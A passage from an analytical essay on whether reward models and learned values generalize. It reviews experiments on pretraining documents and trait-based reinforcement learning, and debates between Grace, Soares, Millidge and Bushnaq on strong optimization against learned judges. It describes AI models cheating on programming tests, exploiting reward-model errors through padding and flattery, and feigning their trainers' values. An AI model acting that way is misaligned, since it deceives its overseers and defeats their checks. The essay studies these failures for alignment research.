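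The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. In the other direction, profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. The first model could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was for following rules over making a profit, so it had the concept even though its choices no longer depended on it.

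Christian and colleagues' reward models kept an inherited difference through tens of thousands of comparisons, which seems to conflict with this result. The results probably differ because the 164 examples set the two motives directly against each other, while people comparing ordinary preference pairs hardly ever have to choose between agency and communion. If so, the number of relevant comparisons matters far more than the total, and a few hundred well-chosen pairs might remove the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models. This is uncertain, though, because the preference for short responses in Clymer and colleagues' tests persisted despite a much larger share of counterexamples.

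Earlier documents also had limited effects in other experiments. Baines and colleagues found that charter documents raised obedience from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When they replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, without written reasoning, the documents' effect on another model fell from 34 percentage points to 8.

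Evidence from documents about AI is similarly mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lowered misalignment scores from 45% to 9% by adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining. Later training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used part of the same data on a larger reasoning model and found that the effect faded on tests less similar to the documents. On tests of agents doing tasks, OpenAI could not distinguish between models trained on good examples, bad examples or neither.

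### Policy evidence: a little training on good behavior

Developers can also change the reward instead of the documents. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a policy's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

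The new policy did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a narrower version, all the added conversations concerned health. That policy improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, its score for honest behavior rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

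Some of the gain could have come from the new policy refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But in cases where neither policy refused, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that pretraining may teach a model many personas and that reinforcement learning can entrench one of them. On this account, rewarding honesty about medicine strengthens a generally honest character, who also cheats less at programming. The results fit this explanation well, but they are weaker evidence about the role of pretraining than the cheese experiment, because the team didn't vary the pretraining. The team also questions how unfamiliar the evaluations were, since many may depend on the same underlying honesty as the training conversations.

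In one control experiment, the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, and the broad improvement disappeared. The direction of the change therefore came from the reward criteria, which people at OpenAI had chosen, though pretraining may explain why the change spread so far.

### Whose concept does the score extend?

The direction was set differently in the cheese and health experiments, probably because the training signal specified more in the health experiment. The cheese chats fitted several values equally well, so the earlier documents determined which one the model learned. The health criteria described what was good about a response, so pretraining had less influence.

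Ordinary preference pairs are closer to the cheese chats, because they often fit more than one reason for preferring a response. If the language model has a concept that matches the labels, the reward model can extend it to text that no labeller has seen. This structured extension is much better than a score that depends on accidents of training, but nothing in the process ensures that the labellers had the same concept in mind.

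The favorable view is that a reward model will usually judge unfamiliar answers much as most people would, because people wrote most of the pretraining text it uses to fill gaps in its training data. This would explain why the reward model agrees with people across many changes of subject and why the explicit models succeed with paraphrases.

The Llama and Gemma results are the best reason to doubt that reward models extend the labellers' concept. If both reward models had learned that concept, they would have given similar rankings. They didn't, so either at least one of them departs from what the labellers would say, or the labellers have no settled view and the choice of base model determined the ranking.

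Developers could look for such cases by training reward models from several families of language models on the same comparisons, then asking people about the questions where the reward models disagree. This would cost little compared with collecting a new dataset, and it would direct labellers to questions their earlier answers left open. It would still miss any mistake that all the families share, and language models from different companies train on much of the same public text.

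## Would a learned concept of value survive strong optimization?

Even if pretraining gives a reward model something close to people's concept of a good outcome, a much stronger optimizer than those in the experiments might still find outcomes that the model scores highly but people would consider bad. Some alignment researchers worry about this in capable systems that would use a learned concept of value to choose among plans with large consequences. There is little direct evidence about such systems, so the dispute rests mostly on analogies and theoretical arguments.

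### Faces and noses

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. An AI might share every human value except the dislike of boredom, and fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), Grace (2022) replies that this only shows what happens when someone sets a whole component of value to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but networks that learn from photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the portraits on thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of generated faces, look obviously abnormal, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo.

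A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. Grace expects a network that learns from many examples to make much smaller errors, and uses *d* for the distance between the values an AI learns and the intended ones. People's values differ too, so *d* needn't be zero for the outcome to be acceptable, though nobody knows how small it must be. Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' values, since its *d* could be any size.

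Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, was unimpressed: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Soares accepts that an AI can learn what a face is, but expects that the most facelike thing it could produce wouldn't look much like a human face. Soares also doubts that anyone can aim an AI at a human concept once the AI has learned it. A reward model is an attempt to do this, since it turns a learned concept into the score that training raises.

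### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Defenders of Grace's analogy answer that image generators turn random numbers into images that resemble their training photographs, rather than searching for the most facelike image. With StyleGAN, the kind of network behind the website, even the most probable random input, all zeros, gives an ordinary face. To get the image Soares describes, you would search for the image that a face classifier scores highest, and such searches tend to produce grotesque results.

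Another kind of image generator, the diffusion model, can do something in between. It can use a classifier to guide a general image generator toward faces. Ideally, it would then draw each image *x* with a probability proportional to

$$p_0(x)\, c(x)^{\gamma},$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the image's ordinary probability, *c*(*x*) is the classifier's probability that it shows a face, and γ is the strength of the guidance. At γ = 1, Bayes' rule makes the result a typical face, provided that the classifier's probabilities are right. As γ grows without limit, only the highest-scoring images remain. This is the same formula as for a policy trained with a KL penalty, with log *c* as the reward and 1/γ as the penalty coefficient.

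Suppose real faces make up 1% of all images and the classifier gives each of them a probability of 0.9. Strange patterns that it rates at almost 1 make up one image in a trillion, and it rates everything else near zero. With the classifier unchanged, samples contain one strange pattern for every nine billion faces at γ = 1 and one for every 270,000 at γ = 100. At γ = 200 there is one for every seven faces, and at γ = 300 there are more than 5,000 for every face. Grace's portraits are like samples at low γ, while Soares is asking about very high γ.

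Critics of the analogy say that a system with goals has to look for unusually good results, not typical ones. Someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one, so they need a judge of quality that stays accurate for unusual essays. An AI that searches for good plans needs the same kind of judge. It can stay close to typical plans for safety, but then it can't improve much on what people already do. One of the critics' predictions would make a good test. They expect that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces could hardly be guided to draw a good face, because it would have no typical faces to stay close to. A future much better than the present might be just as unfamiliar to an AI.

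Grace partly answers this elsewhere in the same essay by questioning whether useful systems must search so hard. A house-tidying robot could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", and keep the house tidy without looking for strange new ways to do so. If strong maximizers behave badly, customers will prefer something weaker. Grace adds that customers would probably still choose systems that are more goal-directed than is best for society, because other people would bear some of the harm.

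Training makes outputs that the reward model overrates more common, whether or not the policy is seeking a high score. The policies that padded their summaries, for example, didn't need to represent the reward model to do so. A different objection, that training a policy on a reward doesn't make it seek reward, may therefore be right about the policy's goals, but it doesn't protect the reward model. Penalizing lies, for instance, may simply build a habit of honesty, but training would still favor any outputs the reward model overrates.

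Soares's test is too strict for judging whether a network has learned the concept of a face. The labels "face" and "not a face" don't determine which of two perfect faces is more facelike, so the image the classifier scores highest depends on arbitrary details of training. Nobody knows which image would most strongly activate a person's face recognition, and it might look bizarre too. The test is fairer for helpfulness, because people can often say which of two good answers is better.

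### Close on average or close everywhere

Grace asks what a disastrous set of values would look like if it were so close to human values that an AI had acquired it through extensive training. The toy case offers a mild example. Let *V* be true quality, *V̂* the learned score, and *X* the set of responses the policy can reach. If the policy picks the response *x̂* in *X* with the highest learned score, the loss in true quality is

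$$L = \max_{x \in X} V(x) - V(\hat{x}).$$

"Longer is better" agrees with true quality on every training answer. *L* is zero if the policy can write at most 300 words, 1 if it can write up to 400, and 3 if it can write up to 600. A single distance *d* can't describe how close two sets of values are, because the damage depends on how far the policy can search. Grace could fairly reply that a few longer training answers would fix this example.

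One version of Grace's claim holds under any amount of optimization. If the learned score is within ε of true quality for *every* response in *X*, then *L* can't exceed 2ε, because the score can overrate the response it ranks highest by at most ε and underrate the best response by at most ε. If the error is at most 0.1 points everywhere, for example, the loss is at most 0.2 points.

Training doesn't provide that guarantee, because a low loss only means that errors are small on average. This still gives some protection if the search is limited. Best-of-*n* never makes a response more than *n* times as probable as it was under the starting policy, so if the average size of the error on the starting policy's responses is ε, the average on the selected responses is at most *n*ε. If ε is 0.01 points, the limit is 0.16 points with 16 samples, but with 60,000 samples it is 600 points, which is too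 high to give any protection.

So a reward model that fails under unlimited search may still be good enough for a limited one. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues similarly that an AI's own motivations needn't resemble human ones if they lead to safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning inputs that give it an opportunity to go rogue. The essay concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still look for the nearest harmful strategy that its other motivations allow. Reward models pose a further difficulty because the policy writes the inputs they score. As the policy becomes more capable, *X* grows, and developers can't list in advance the responses on which the score has to be right.

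A small average error is also less reassuring when a single mistake can do great harm. If one generated portrait in a million is garbled, it does little harm and the developers can learn from it. But suppose one response in a billion is a disaster that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-1,000 sampling would select such a response for about one prompt in a million, so over a million prompts the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

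That calculation assumes the policy finds the errors only by chance. Reinforcement learning can find them much faster if they follow a consistent pattern, such as reward models' shared tendency to overrate lists and padded summaries.

### Is judging easier than doing?

In 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a broader case for optimism. Millidge thinks an AI's alignment will probably extend to new situations further than its capabilities do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. A common argument for catastrophe relies on the opposite claim. Millidge's idea came from a conjecture, made in a paper on RLHF, that reward models usually generalize better than policies.

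Part of Millidge's evidence is that developers can often make a reward model by adding a linear layer or a small network to a language model. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns about them in pretraining with almost no extra training. Both observations are fair, but the small head only shows that the concept is easy to extract, not that the extracted version is robust. In the toy case, the correct head has weights of 0 and 1 and the faulty one has two weights of one half, so both are equally small. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models withstood optimization better, which is hard to explain if reward models only need the concept to be easy to extract.

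Millidge also argues that a judge can be cautious and treat anything uncertain as bad, while an agent acting in the world has to handle uncertainty much more precisely. This would help if reward models had reliable estimates of their own uncertainty. Kang and colleagues showed that training can give a reward model a low default score for unfamiliar questions. But a response can score highly because it has so much of a familiar feature, and if the members of an ensemble all overrate that feature, their scores won't show much disagreement. This kind of caution would also penalize good outcomes that are new.

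Another argument comes from complexity theory. For many problems, such as mathematical proofs, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. But the rarer good solutions are, the more accurate the judge must be. Suppose an AI draws plans at random and only one in a million is good. The judge accepts every good plan and 1% of the bad ones, so it is right 99% of the time. It will then accept about 10,000 bad plans for every good one. For half of the accepted plans to be good, the judge could accept only about one bad plan in a million. A proof checker can meet this standard because it applies exact rules to every step, but nobody has such rules for helpfulness or harm.

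Finally, Millidge argues that most human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can make it happen. But a child's wants don't have to match anyone else's, whereas a reward model's scores have to match other people's judgements. Most situations people judge also aren't chosen to fool them, and when they are, as in fraud, people often judge badly.

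Millidge concedes that a policy might find a reward model's weak points if it optimized directly against the model without restraint, especially if the policy had much greater capacity than the reward model, as Millidge says is typical of current systems. This concession covers most of what worries Soares. They disagree partly about how well networks learn values, but more about whether anyone will optimize that hard against what the networks learn.

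### An obstacle other than overfitting

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, reached the opposite conclusion to Millidge in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, published on August 19, 2026. Bushnaq expects future AIs to fail because of what training rewards, rather than because they overfit their training data or misunderstand what people want. Bushnaq first observes that a training environment is never quite what its designers think it is, because some labels are wrong, the code has bugs, and the AI finds strategies that nobody considered.

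Capabilities can survive these flaws because being smart lowers almost any loss. If a developer who meant to train a model on weather data accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still learn a lot, and even cheating a good test takes skill. Good values don't have this advantage, because an AI with exactly the intended values would sometimes tell graders things they didn't want to hear, or question whether solving millions of calculus problems was the best use of its time. An AI with slightly different values that took every opportunity to raise its score would do better. Training therefore selects for the wrong values from the start, even on familiar examples.

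Bushnaq then argues that a capable model will correct small flaws in its beliefs more reliably than small flaws in its values. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. If it relies on that rule when designing a bridge, the wrong answer will cause trouble, and a capable model can trace the error and correct it. Suppose training has also left the model with a desire to be nice mixed with a desire to make people depend on it. Nothing in the world will contradict the second desire. The model might decide to change it, but it would use its current values to decide, and it could just as easily drop the niceness. Bushnaq compares this to human evolution. People try to calm an adrenaline rush that evolved for escaping tigers when it hurts them in a math test, but they use condoms without feeling that they have failed, even though evolution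 selected for reproduction.

This argument is mainly about the goals that policies learn, so an AI could be an excellent judge of outcomes, as Millidge expects, and still have the problem Bushnaq describes. The first half of the argument also applies to reward models. Suppose labellers choose a flattering answer over a better, more honest one 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the flattering answer scores about 0.4 points higher, and more labels of the same kind won't change that. Random mistakes are less harmful. If people would choose the better answer 95% of the time but random errors flip a quarter of the labels, the gap that minimizes the loss shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0, but the better answer still scores higher. A reward model can therefore reward flattery without overfitting, even if it learns the labellers' standard perfectly and extends it everywhere.

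The weak step in Bushnaq's argument is the one from which policy would score best to which policy training produces. Training starts from a pretrained model and stops well short of the lowest possible loss, so a policy with somewhat better values might be easier to reach than the one that exploits the reward most cleverly. OpenAI's experiment with health conversations, in which a little training on good behavior also reduced cheating at programming, suggests that this sometimes happens. Bushnaq shows that there is pressure toward the wrong values but doesn't estimate how strong it is.

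The claim about self-correction is stronger, but it applies fully only once people stop supervising, because until then their judgements can still correct a policy or a reward model from outside. Bushnaq grants that an AI might also come to want whatever values its trainers intended, but someone would first have to instill that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's other desires.

### A judge that keeps learning

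The faces in Grace's example came from optimization against a learned judge. StyleGAN trains a generator to raise the score its images get from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs. The generator ends up drawing good faces because the discriminator keeps learning too. Whenever the generator produces images that the discriminator scores too highly, further training lowers the scores of similar images. Critics of Grace's analogy predict that the faces would soon become strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued.

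A reward model can also keep learning, since developers can collect comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrain it. But a person has to judge those outputs, whereas a discriminator learns from real and generated images that the training program labels automatically. People can see at a glance whether a picture shows a face, but they can't easily tell whether a complicated plan will turn out well or whether a result that looks good really is.

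Some researchers conclude that feedback alone can't align a strong optimizer. Developers have to notice that a reward model has failed before they can repair it, and their judgment of how well things are going is another proxy that a strong optimizer can exploit. More optimistic researchers reply that people are inconsistent mostly about borderline cases. Nearly everyone would reject a plan that killed people if they understood it, and watching other AI systems debate the plan could help them understand it. Critics answer that this works only if exposing a bad plan is almost always easier than disguising it, because a strong optimizer will look for the exceptions.

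Researchers could study this on a small scale by training a policy and its reward model in alternating rounds. In each round, people would label a fixed number of the policy's new outputs, with help from an AI critic, and the reward model would learn from those labels. Experts with much more time would then check a separate sample for outputs that the reward model had overrated. The researchers would repeat the experiment with more capable policies and equally capable critics. If overrated outputs became rarer as both improved, that would support Millidge's view that judging extends further than doing. If they became more common, that would mean continued feedback protects less well as policies grow more capable.
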